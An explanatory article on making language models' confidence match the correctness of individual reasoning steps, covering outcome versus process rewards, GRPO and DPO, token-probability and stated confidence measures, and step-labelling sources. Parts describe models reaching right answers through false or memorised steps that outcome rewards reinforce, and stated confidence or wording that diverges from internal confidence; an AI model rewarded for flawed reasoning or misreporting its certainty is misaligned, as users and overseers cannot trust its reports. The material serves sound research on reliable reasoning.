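# Training a Language Model's Confidence to Match the Correctness of Its Reasoning Steps

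## Reasoning chains, token probabilities and how models are trained on them

A large language model is a neural network that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Given a problem in mathematics, law or science, current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Some of the steps are wrong, and these read as smoothly as the correct ones. Some researchers try to train a model so that its confidence matches the correctness of its steps, with high confidence in a step that follows from the earlier ones and low confidence in a step that does not. "Confidence" may mean the probabilities the model computes as it writes, or a figure it gives when asked how sure it is.

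### How a model writes a chain

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to one and are called the next-token distribution. The software picks one token from this distribution, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process never changes earlier tokens, so the model can correct a mistake only by writing more. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

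The text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning chain. A step is one segment of it, usually a sentence or a line, that somebody can judge correct or incorrect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Alignment Makes Reasoning LLMs More Reliable*, write the question as $x$ and the steps as $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_m$. The context of step $j$ is then everything that stands before it:

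$$q_j = [x, s_1, \ldots, s_{j-1}]$$

The model $\pi_\theta$, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, draws step $s_j$ from the distribution $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q_j)$. So each step depends on the earlier ones, including any that are wrong.

Take a small problem. A shop sells pens at 2 pounds for 3, and a buyer of 12 gets 25% off. What does that buyer pay? A correct chain has four steps:

1. 12 pens make 4 groups of 3.
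2. 4 groups at 2 pounds each cost 8 pounds.
3. 25% of 8 is 2, so 2 pounds come off.
4. 8 − 2 = 6, so the buyer pays 6 pounds.

A faulty chain has the same first two steps. Its third step is "25% of 8 is 4", and its fourth subtracts 4 from 8 and gets 4. Suppose that after the words "25% of 8 is" the model gives the token "2" a probability of 0.7 and the token "4" a probability of 0.2. On average, one in five chains sampled from that point would make this error. The fourth step's "4" is correct given the 4-pound discount already in the context. Only one of the four steps is wrong, but the chain's final answer is wrong as a result.

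### Rewarding the answer or rewarding the steps

There are two places to put the feedback. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, distinguished outcome-based supervision, which judges the final result, from process-based supervision, which judges each step on the way. Outcomes are cheap to judge when a problem has a known answer: a program extracts the model's answer, tidies its format and compares it with the reference, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes. Steps need a reader. For Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, human labellers marked some 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. (Later work has looked for cheaper labels, in sampled continuations or, in *LeanPRM* (2026), in proof-checking software.)

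Most reasoning training is now based on whether the final answer is correct, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several chains for each question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the chains whose answers pass more likely. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls RLVR the standard method and notes that it works only where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and competitive programming.

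The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For one question the model samples a group of $G$ chains. Chain $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, which in RLVR is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is not. The algorithm then computes an advantage, a number that says how much better or worse the chain did than its siblings:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

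Here "mean" is the average reward in the group and "std" is the standard deviation of those rewards. Training raises the probability of the tokens in chains with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in chains with a negative advantage. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy. Every token in a chain receives the same advantage, whichever step it belongs to.

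Four chains for the pens problem show the consequence. A and B are sound, C makes two mistakes that cancel out, and D is the faulty chain from above.

| Chain | Step three | Step four | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% of 8 is 2 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | 25% of 8 is 2 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 1 | +0.58 |
| C | 25% of 8 is 4 | 8 − 4 = 6 | 1 | +0.58 |
| D | 25% of 8 is 4 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 0 | −1.73 |

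In chain D, training pushes down the probability of three good steps as strongly as that of the bad one. Chain C is more troubling because its answer is right, so training pushes up the probability of the false sentence "25% of 8 is 4" as strongly as that of the true sentence in chains A and B.

### How often a right answer hides a wrong step

A model can reach the right answer by accident in many ways besides the one in Chain C. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted them into six kinds in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. For example, a model may work out $x = -5$ when the correct value is $x = 5$, but the question asks only for the absolute value. It may reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Or it may make no progress for several lines and then write down the correct result without deriving it. They call this last kind a miracle step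 and suspect that the model recalls the answer from memory. When they made the model answer with no working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% for the other kinds.

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a "flawed positive" as a chain whose final answer matches the reference but which has at least one logically invalid step. Across three open models, 20 to 40% of the chains with correct answers were flawed positives. As one model trained with RLVR, its accuracy rose steadily while the share of flawed positives stayed at around 30%. Counting flawed positives as failures during training improved scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, though the gains came more slowly at first.

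The judge in those counts was another language model, Qwen3-32B, and a judge with different standards would give different percentages. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, used o3-mini as the judge on a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles and found at least one flaw in 67.2% of the chains with correct answers, a far higher figure. They found no flaw in 18.7% of the chains with wrong answers. Stronger models reach right answers through flawed reasoning less often, but they still do it. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions on which their small baseline model had reached the right answer only by bad reasoning. On these questions, the reasoning was flawed for 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The set was designed to be hard, so those rates are a poor guide to how the models do on ordinary questions.

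In the study by Uesato and colleagues, human raters judged the reasoning in models' solutions to school word problems much like the one about pens. In its headline comparison, models trained on final answers alone made a reasoning error in 12.4% of the problems they got right, against 3.8% for the best step-based method. But the 12.4% comes from a model that started from five worked examples in its prompt. A model that first learned to imitate human-written solutions, and was then trained on final answers, had an error rate of 3.7%. In both runs, a separate model picked the best of many samples. The raters also disagreed enough that the 12.4% could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%. On this evidence, training on final answers does not have to produce bad reasoning, but it does little to repair bad reasoning that is already there.

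There is a serious argument on the other side. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, point out that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, and that this alone tilts GRPO towards soundness. Let $p$ be the share of chains that are sound throughout, $h_s$ the chance that a sound chain gets the right answer and $h_f$ the chance that a flawed one does. For a large group, the average advantages come out as

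$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(h_s - h_f)}{\text{std}} \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p\,(h_s - h_f)}{\text{std}}$$

Whenever $h_s$ is larger than $h_f$, the first is positive and the second negative, so sound chains should become more common. The paper also reports that RLVR raised the rate at which a 32-billion-parameter model got both the answer and the reasoning right, as judged by a smaller model.

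The theorem is correct, but it is about averages. With $p = 0.5$, $h_s = 0.9$ and $h_f = 0.3$, flawed chains have an average advantage of −0.61, consistent with the theorem. But the 30% of them that reach the right answer each get +0.82, the same as a sound chain that succeeds, and they make up a quarter of all rewarded chains. The difference in average advantage between sound and flawed chains also shrinks as $h_f$ approaches $h_s$, which happens when a model can recall an answer it cannot derive. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern: on many hard questions, the reasoning behind right answers stayed poor throughout training. The argument also treats each chain as sound or unsound as a whole, so it provides no way to identify a particular faulty step.

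### Aiming the training at a step

One version of GRPO does target individual steps. A reward model scores every step, the algorithm normalises those scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the chain. Suppose the group contains only chains A and D, correct steps score 1 and incorrect steps score 0, and D's fourth step counts as correct because its subtraction is correct. The advantages along chain D are then −1.51, −1.89, −2.27 and +0.38. Step three gets the largest penalty and step four gets none, but steps one and two are still penalised for the error that comes after them. *DeepSeekMath* found that this version beat the outcome version on two benchmarks for a small model. It requires a reward model that can tell good steps from bad.

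The other main tool compares two texts directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it for human preferences between whole responses, and it needs no reward model and no sampling during training. Each training example is a prompt $x$, a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$. For either text $y$, a ratio $\rho(y)$ compares two models:

$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

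$\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was at the start. The ratio therefore says how much more or less likely a text has become since then. The loss that training tries to make small, averaged over all the pairs, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how sensitive the loss is to changes in the two ratios, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

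The method can compare single steps as well as whole responses. In Chen and colleagues' version, the prompt becomes the context $q_j$, and the two texts are rival versions of the next step. In the pens example, the context would be the question plus steps one and two, the preferred text "25% of 8 is 2" and the rejected text "25% of 8 is 4". Before training, both ratios equal 1, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If the preferred text becomes twice as likely and the rejected text half as likely, then with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls to 0.22.

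The DPO loss falls to the same value if the true sentence becomes half as likely and the false one an eighth as likely, because DPO constrains the ratio between the two probabilities but not their absolute levels. This is harmless if the model only has to choose the better step, but it is a problem if the probability is to be read as a degree of confidence.

### Can confidence fall at step three?

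Both algorithms change token probabilities, so they also change the model's confidence in what it writes, even if nobody intended that. Rewarding chain C often enough makes the model more confident that a quarter of 8 is 4. The rest of the subject concerns whether training can deliberately do the opposite, lowering the model's confidence at step three, where the reasoning goes wrong, while keeping it high on the correct steps.

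Token probabilities may not reveal an error in a model's reasoning. The model that wrote "25% of 8 is 4" gave "4" a fair probability, and the sentence reads like any other. Chen and colleagues hold that token probabilities mostly reflect fluency and familiar patterns, and only weakly reflect whether a deduction is valid. But the model's internal state may already contain some trace of the error that training could use. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted mistakes in problems and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the internal state of a one-billion-parameter model. Given one flawed and one sound item, the classifiers ranked them correctly about 80 to 84% of the time, and this figure did not change across thirteen checkpoints of RLVR. The result comes from a single small model, but it suggests that there is a signal of errors that outcome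 rewards neither create nor sharpen.

Token probabilities are practical to use because the model has already computed them in order to write, so they need little extra computation. Gai and colleagues describe step labels as "expensive and scarce", and say this is why the field fell back on outcome rewards. A separate model that judges steps is cheaper than a person but still has to run on every step. Chen and colleagues measured 2.9 seconds per step for a judging model, against 0.03 seconds to turn the token probabilities into a confidence score. If that score dropped at "25% of 8 is 4", a program could stop the chain there and try the step again.

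## What a model's confidence can mean

A program that stops a chain of reasoning at a bad step needs a score to decide when to stop, and researchers have proposed many. Scores computed from the next-token distribution measure only the model's confidence in its choice of the next word. Others measure its confidence in a claim or a final answer. The two kinds can disagree, because a model can spread its probability over many ways of phrasing a correct step, or put nearly all of it on a wrong digit.

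### Confidence in the next token

Write $p_t(v)$ for the probability that the model gives token $v$ at position $t$, and $y_t$ for the token that the software picks there. The simplest measure is $p_t(y_t)$, the probability of the chosen token. In the pens problem it was 0.7 for the "2" in a correct chain and 0.2 for the "4" in the faulty one. Over a passage of $n$ tokens, the usual summary is perplexity:

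$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t(y_t)\Big)$$

Lower perplexity means higher confidence. Perplexity is 1 if every token has a probability of 1, and 4 if every token has a probability of 1/4.

Token entropy also takes in the tokens that the software did not pick:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Suppose that in the pens problem the remaining 0.1 goes to a single third token. The entropy before the digit is then 0.80 nats, whether the chain continues with "2" or "4". So entropy at that position can show that an error was possible, but not whether it happened.

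Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use only the $k$ most likely tokens, with probabilities $p_t^{(1)}, \ldots, p_t^{(k)}$. Their method is known as DeepConf, and its token confidence is

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_t^{(j)}$$

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) explains why a larger $C_t$ indicates higher confidence, even though a negative log-probability usually measures surprise. When the top candidate takes nearly all the probability, the other candidates have tiny probabilities with very negative logarithms, and these make $C_t$ large. The score has no upper limit, so it is not a probability.

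Self-certainty, which Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) introduced in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, compares the next-token distribution with a uniform one, in which all $V$ tokens of the vocabulary are equally likely. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\text{Self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v}\log\big(V\,p_t(v)\big)$$

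*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses self-certainty as a training reward and notes that entropy also amounts to a distance from the uniform distribution, but in the reverse direction. Entropy weights the logarithm of each token's probability by that probability, so the plausible candidates usually dominate, whereas self-certainty weights all tokens equally. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the token the model writes supplies only one of 100,000 terms, so self-certainty mostly reflects how little probability is left for implausible tokens. If those tokens share a total probability of 0.01 evenly, self-certainty is about 4.6, and if they share 0.0001, it is about 9.2.

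The name "self-certainty" is ambiguous because Fu and colleagues also use it for the chain-wide average of their own top-$k$ score. The two measures differ only by the constant $\log V$ when $k$ equals the whole vocabulary, but they can behave quite differently when $k$ is small.

### A harmless choice and a confident mistake

Suppose the model is about to begin the third step of the pens problem. It gives "So", "Then", "Now" and "Next" a probability of 0.25 each, and all four lead to the correct sentence "25% of 8 is 2". The entropy is

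$$-4 \times 0.25 \log 0.25 = \log 4 \approx 1.39 \text{ nats}$$

Now suppose that in another run the model has reached the digit. It gives the wrong "4" a probability of 0.97 and the right "2" a probability of 0.03:

$$-(0.97 \log 0.97 + 0.03 \log 0.03) \approx 0.03 + 0.11 \approx 0.13 \text{ nats}$$

The entropy is ten times as high where the choice of token doesn't affect correctness as where the model makes a mistake. Entropy can therefore be high when the logic is certain and low when the model is wrong. The other measures of the next token have the same problem. The self-certainty values in the table assume a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, with a total probability of 0.0001 shared evenly among the unlisted ones.

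| Measure | Four harmless connectives | Wrong digit at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen token | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Token entropy (low means confident) | 1.39 | 0.13 |
| DeepConf's token confidence, $k = 2$ | 1.39 | 1.77 |
| Self-certainty | 9.21 | 9.21 |

Real connectives are less interchangeable than these four. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) recorded the probabilities that reasoning models gave to the first word of each new paragraph. One 32-billion-parameter model gave "Wait" an average probability of 15% in chains that ended in a right answer and 26% in chains that ended in a wrong one. For "Therefore", the averages were 4% and 2%. So the choice of connective can give some information about whether a chain is going well. But in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) had difficulty explaining entropy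 peaks in individual chains by the meaning of the text. They also found that words such as "But" and "Wait" may appear more often in correct chains.

### Confidence in a claim or an answer

One way round the problem of wording is to ask about the finished text. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which Anthropic published in 2022, the model first proposes an answer. A second prompt then asks whether the answer is correct, and the researchers read off the probability of the reply "true":

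$$P(\text{True}) = p(\text{"true"} \mid \text{question, proposed answer, "Is this correct?"})$$

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, apply this to reasoning in two ways. They either ask about the whole chain at once or ask about each statement, given the ones before it, and average the results. If the three good steps of the faulty pens chain scored 0.95 each and the false one 0.1, the average would be 0.74, which looks respectable for a chain that ends in the wrong price. (For their training runs, they asked about the whole chain at once.)

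Stated confidence is a figure or phrase that the model writes. In *ConfTuner* (2025), the model writes "Confidence: " after its answer and then a whole number from 0 to 100. The model computes a probability for each of these numbers, as it does for any other token, so a researcher can read the full distribution over them:

$$q_i = \frac{p(i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{100} p(j)}$$

If $q_{80}$ is 0.4 and $q_{50}$ is 0.35, the model will often write "80", and a reader who sees only that figure cannot know that "50" was nearly as likely.

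Other measures infer confidence from what the model does when it answers, rather than asking the model for it. Jang and colleagues describe earlier methods that sample $N$ chains and use the share that agree on an answer as its confidence. Three of the four pens chains answer "6", so that answer gets a confidence of 0.75, even though one of the three, chain C, reaches it through false reasoning.

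Answer-probe confidence uses a single chain. A program cuts the chain after step $j$, makes the model answer at once and records how often it gives answer $a$:

$$A_j(a) = P(a \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_j, \text{"The answer is"})$$

Hwang and colleagues calculate this without repeated sampling by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's digits, each conditional on the digits before it. The result is the model's confidence in an answer given the reasoning so far. After the false step "25% of 8 is 4", a model that can subtract will nearly always answer 4, so the probe gives a high reading for "4" and a low one for "6". The probe shows which answer the model is likely to give, but it does not test whether step three was valid.

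*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a single step. It samples ten continuations of up to 200 tokens from the text before the step, and a judge counts how many agree with the original step. This solves the problem of the four connectives, since all ten continuations would make the same point and the step would score 1. But it wouldn't catch the wrong digit, which about 97 in 100 continuations would repeat. P(True) and stated confidence could catch that error, because the model processes the finished sentence again, followed by a different question.

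### Which measures are self-reports?

A self-report is ordinarily a person's statement about their own state, such as "I'm fairly sure it's six pounds". It can be true or false, and the speaker can be careless or dishonest. A next-token probability is a tendency that researchers measure from the outside. The 0.2 for "4" is the model's tendency to write "4" at that point, not a statement that 4 has a one-in-five chance of being right. It could reflect doubt about the arithmetic or just how often "4" follows "8 is" in the training text. Answer probes and resampling are also observations of the model's behaviour.

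A written "80%" is a claim. P(True) is similar because its prompt also elicits a judgement, although researchers record the probability of that judgement rather than the judgement itself. Neither measure has to draw on the process that produced the answer. In *Confidence Under the Hood* (2024), the prompt begins "A language model was asked", gives the question and the answer, and ends with "How certain are you of the model's answer?" Any other model could reply to that prompt. The term "self-report" therefore describes the form of these measures and is not evidence that the model has introspected.

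### From token scores to a step score

A step contains many tokens, so scoring it means combining the probabilities of the chosen tokens. One way is to multiply them. The geometric mean, which is the $n$-th root of that product for a step of $n$ tokens and the inverse of perplexity, removes the direct effect of length. The minimum keeps only the probability of the least likely token. Three invented steps show how these choices differ.

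| Step | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens: one at 0.2, the rest at 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 20 tokens: one at 0.2, the rest at 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 40 tokens, all at 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The product gives the long step without a weak point about the same score as the short step with a doubtful digit. The geometric mean separates those two, but it dilutes the doubtful digit more as the step gets longer. The minimum picks out the digit in both steps that have one, but it can also pick out a harmless connective. A step that opens with "So" at 0.25 and continues at 0.99 has a minimum of 0.25, nearly as low as the score for the false digit. A longer step also has more chances to contain an unlikely token.

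Most practical methods fall between the mean and the minimum. Gwak and colleagues average the entropy of all the tokens in a step. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GUT*, argue that a plain average misses local uncertainty, so they average over short windows inside the step and keep the most uncertain windows, or those at the beginning or the end.

Fu and colleagues also object to averaging over whole chains, because confident stretches can hide a breakdown. They instead average $C_t$ over a sliding window and score the chain by its lowest window, the lowest tenth of its windows or its final stretch. But their windows hold 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, many times the length of the pens solution, so even the lowest window cannot isolate a step. If a chain is shorter than the window, its lowest-window score is just the mean over the whole chain. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* reports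 that, with a window of 2,048 tokens, this was true of 44% of the answered chains on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 75% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

Kang and colleagues defend the plain average, arguing that it reflects an early error because the error lowers confidence in later steps too. In their example, a solution to a quadratic equation has a mistake in the first step. Self-certainty stayed lower through the flawless algebra that followed than at the same stage of a correct solution, while perplexity was similar in both. This is a single example, and it also suggests a problem with judging steps individually. If confidence stays low after an error, a low score at step four may be due to a mistake at step three.

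Some methods build this carry-over into the formula. In one that Gani and colleagues use, called Recurrent Confidence Chain, a step's score $c_j$ is mixed with the running score of the steps before it:

$$r_j = \delta\,c_j + (1-\delta)\,r_{j-1}$$

If the steps in the pens example score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 and $\delta$ is 0.5, the running scores are 0.90, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.73. The false third step rises from 0.2 to 0.55, and the valid subtraction after it falls from 0.9 to 0.73. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) passes scores in the other direction, adding to each step a discounted share of the scores that follow. Carrying scores between steps may help to rate a whole chain, but it makes the error harder to locate.

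### Do stated and token-based confidence agree?

*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) found only a low correlation, from question to question, between a model's probabilistic confidence and the confidence it states in words. Grouping the questions into ten bins usually made the correlation much higher, so the two agree better on average than in individual cases. The correlation also varied by dataset. One GPT model showed a clear trend on one dataset and almost no relation on another.

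Hwang and colleagues report far higher correlations, from 0.80 to 0.99 in four models, between self-reported confidence and a score computed from connectives. The score is the probability of connectives that go with right answers minus the probability of those that go with wrong ones. The correlation of 0.80 was not statistically significant, which at the usual threshold implies six data points or fewer. Each data point is therefore probably an average over a group of chains, and the results fit the earlier pattern.

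In machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found little to no correlation between two models' written ratings and their token probabilities and entropies. When the models rated each token with a number, the rank correlations between these ratings and token probability ranged from −0.14 to 0.13.

Gani and colleagues studied the wording of reasoning chains rather than stated confidence figures. A judge model rated how decisive each step sounded. Across seven models, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.45 with DeepConf's score for the same step, but only 0.21 with Recurrent Confidence Chain and 0.16 with resampling, so the result depends heavily on which internal measure a researcher picks. The 0.45 may also overstate how well the models' wording matches their internal confidence, because DeepConf, as Gani and colleagues note, follows the surface of the text, which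 the judge was also rating.

Training can move the decisiveness of a model's wording and its token probabilities in opposite directions. Gani and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version trained to imitate long reasoning chains. On graduate-level science questions, the trained version's wording was less decisive (0.46, against 0.80 for the original), but its token confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was higher (0.79, against 0.74). Because its token confidence did not fall, the trained version's added hesitation and self-correction look like a style copied from those chains.

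All these comparisons depend on the prompt used when measuring token probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four sets of short questions, keeping each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changing only the text before the answer. The geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities averaged 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. A right answer scored higher than a wrong one on this measure 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt. The figure for stated confidence was 70%, which is better than token probability after the bare question but worse than token probability after the original prompt.

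Most of that change came from the instruction, even when it asked only for a short guess and did not mention confidence. A plausible reason is the connective problem on the scale of a whole answer. A bare question allows many forms of reply, so a terse answer is unlikely no matter how well the model knows it.

Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is written. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers, models stated 0.06 more confidence in a dataset's standard answer than in a plausible wrong one. On the one dataset that lists several correct spellings, they stated 0.11 more confidence in the standard spelling than in an equally correct alternative. The models answered without reasoning first, so the size of these effects within a chain of reasoning is unknown. Still, a cut-off for token confidence that works under one prompt may fail under another, even for the same model and answer.

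## What makes a reasoning step correct, and who decides

To train a model's confidence in individual steps, researchers need each step labeled as correct or incorrect. But "correct" can mean several things, and a source of labels may be good at detecting one of them and poor at detecting another.

### Four properties of a step

A step can be true, meaning that it agrees with the question and the facts. It can follow from the question and the earlier steps. It can help, by doing part of the work the solution needs. And it can lead to the right answer, meaning that the chain continuing from it reaches that answer. A step may have only some of these properties. In the correct pens chain, "25% of 8 is 2" has all four.

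| Step | True? | Follows? | Helps? | Leads to the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stray remark: "12 is an even number" | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A leap straight after step one: "So the buyer pays 6 pounds" | yes | yes, but without working | yes | yes |
| Chain D, step three: "25% of 8 is 4" | no | no | no | no |
| Chain D, step four: "8 − 4 = 4, so the buyer pays 4 pounds" | the sum is, the price isn't | yes | no | no |
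| Chain C, step three: "25% of 8 is 4" | no | no | no | yes |
| Chain C, step four: "8 − 4 = 6, so the buyer pays 6 pounds" | the price is, the sum isn't | no | no | yes |

Chains C and D have the same third step in the same context and differ only in the last column. Whether a step leads to the right answer therefore depends on both the step and what the model writes next.

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts the field's criteria similarly. Its "groundedness" is truth relative to the question and any documents supplied with it, and its "validity" covers correct inference and calculation. Its "utility" covers the last two columns, because a step can be useful either by belonging to a known solution or by making the right answer likely. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, 5 + 7 = 12 is always true, but it's useful only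 if 12 and the other two numbers can make 24.

Their other criterion is coherence, which means that the earlier steps supply what the current step needs. The leap to 6 pounds is valid, because a reader could work it out, but incoherent. How many intermediate steps a chain may skip is partly a matter of taste. One group of annotators marked the statement "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step in a science explanation, and another group marked it as unnecessary.

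Long chains that backtrack are even harder to label. If a model tries a 4-pound discount, notices the mistake and withdraws the step, that step was false but the reasoning was sound overall. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing measures would penalize such a step, because their designers did not have self-correcting chains in mind.

### Human labels

Lightman and colleagues collected the 800,000 labels in the PRM800K dataset by asking labellers to mark reasoning steps as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and it makes progress towards a solution. A neutral step meets the first three conditions but makes no progress. Every other step is negative. The labels therefore reflect usefulness as well as truth and validity, so "12 is an even number" would presumably count as neutral.

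Early in the project, solutions were built one step at a time from steps that labellers had approved, and some got stuck adding one neutral step after another. But how neutral steps were counted made little difference when a model trained on the labels chose between finished solutions. It picked a right answer for 78.2% of test problems when the researchers counted neutral steps as good, and for 77.4% when they counted them as bad.

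Labellers saw the right final answer but no reference solution. To join the main phase, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions, which still allows a lot of disagreement. The researchers mainly chose solutions that had wrong answers but that their current scoring model rated highly. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer, so labellers can have seen few chains like C, which has a right answer but bad reasoning.

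In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, also marks only the first error, on the grounds that the correctness of later steps becomes debatable once a chain has gone wrong. In chain D, the mark falls on step three, and step four gets no label. The *ProcessBench* annotators looked for miscalculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications. Under these criteria, a useless remark would count as correct, but the leap to 6 pounds might not.

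Even experts found this hard. Three annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics read each solution, and if they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more until three agreed. About 30% of the solutions were discarded because no three did. Among the solutions kept, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed ones from Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems, compared with 95.9% of the sound ones from GSM8K, a set of school problems.

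The human annotators also found reasoning errors in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers on GSM8K and 51.8% of those on Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open models of 2024, but the result supports the earlier counts, which used language models as judges.

First-error labels leave much of a wrong chain unlabelled. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems and found that more than 85% of the points where its reasoning turned from valid to invalid came in the first 30% of the chain. The model then usually continued at length with steps consistent with the mistake.

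Researchers who are only taking measurements can ignore the steps that follow an error. *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drops them when comparing token entropy on correct and incorrect steps, so that an earlier error can't distort the comparison. Training is harder, because the model will assign some confidence to those steps whether or not anyone has decided what that confidence should be.

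### Labels from sampled continuations

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls it the central challenge for step-scoring models to get reliable labels without having people annotate everything. The best-known answer comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, who define the quality of a step as its potential to reach the right answer. A model writes $N$ continuations from step $j$, and a program compares each final answer with the reference. The step then gets a soft or a hard label:

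$$y_j^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of continuations with the right answer}}{N} \qquad y_j^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if at least one has it} \\ 0 & \text{if none has} \end{cases}$$

Both labels measure only the last column of the table. Suppose that after "25% of 8 is 4", one continuation in five still reaches 6 pounds, because the model either corrects the mistake or makes a second one that cancels it. The soft label is then 0.2 on average. With eight continuations, the false step gets a hard label of "correct" with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, about 0.83. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If a sound step leads to the right answer only 5% of the time because the remaining steps are difficult, it gets a hard label of "wrong" with probability $0.95^8$, about 0.66.

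Wang and colleagues judged 160 steps from school problems and found that hard labels based on four continuations matched their own judgement 86% of the time. Accuracy fell when they sampled more continuations. They suspected that false positives were the cause, as the calculation would predict.

A result from Zhu and colleagues suggests that valid steps are often marked as wrong on harder problems. They took failed chains, went back to the last valid step and sampled new continuations. In more than 20% of cases, at least one continuation reached the right answer. In the rest, none did, so a hard label would have marked a valid step as wrong. The model was small and the problems were difficult. A stronger model would recover more often, so a step's label can change when a different model writes the continuations, even if the step stays the same.

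Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how much the source of labels matters. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which scores reasoning steps, on labels from continuations, from a critic and from PRM800K's human annotators. They tested each version in two ways. On ProcessBench, each version had to find the first error in a solution or judge the solution sound. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a model that judges every solution sound scores zero. In the other test, each version chose one of eight solutions and was graded only on the final answer.

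| Source of labels | Training samples | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of four sets | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Critic | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

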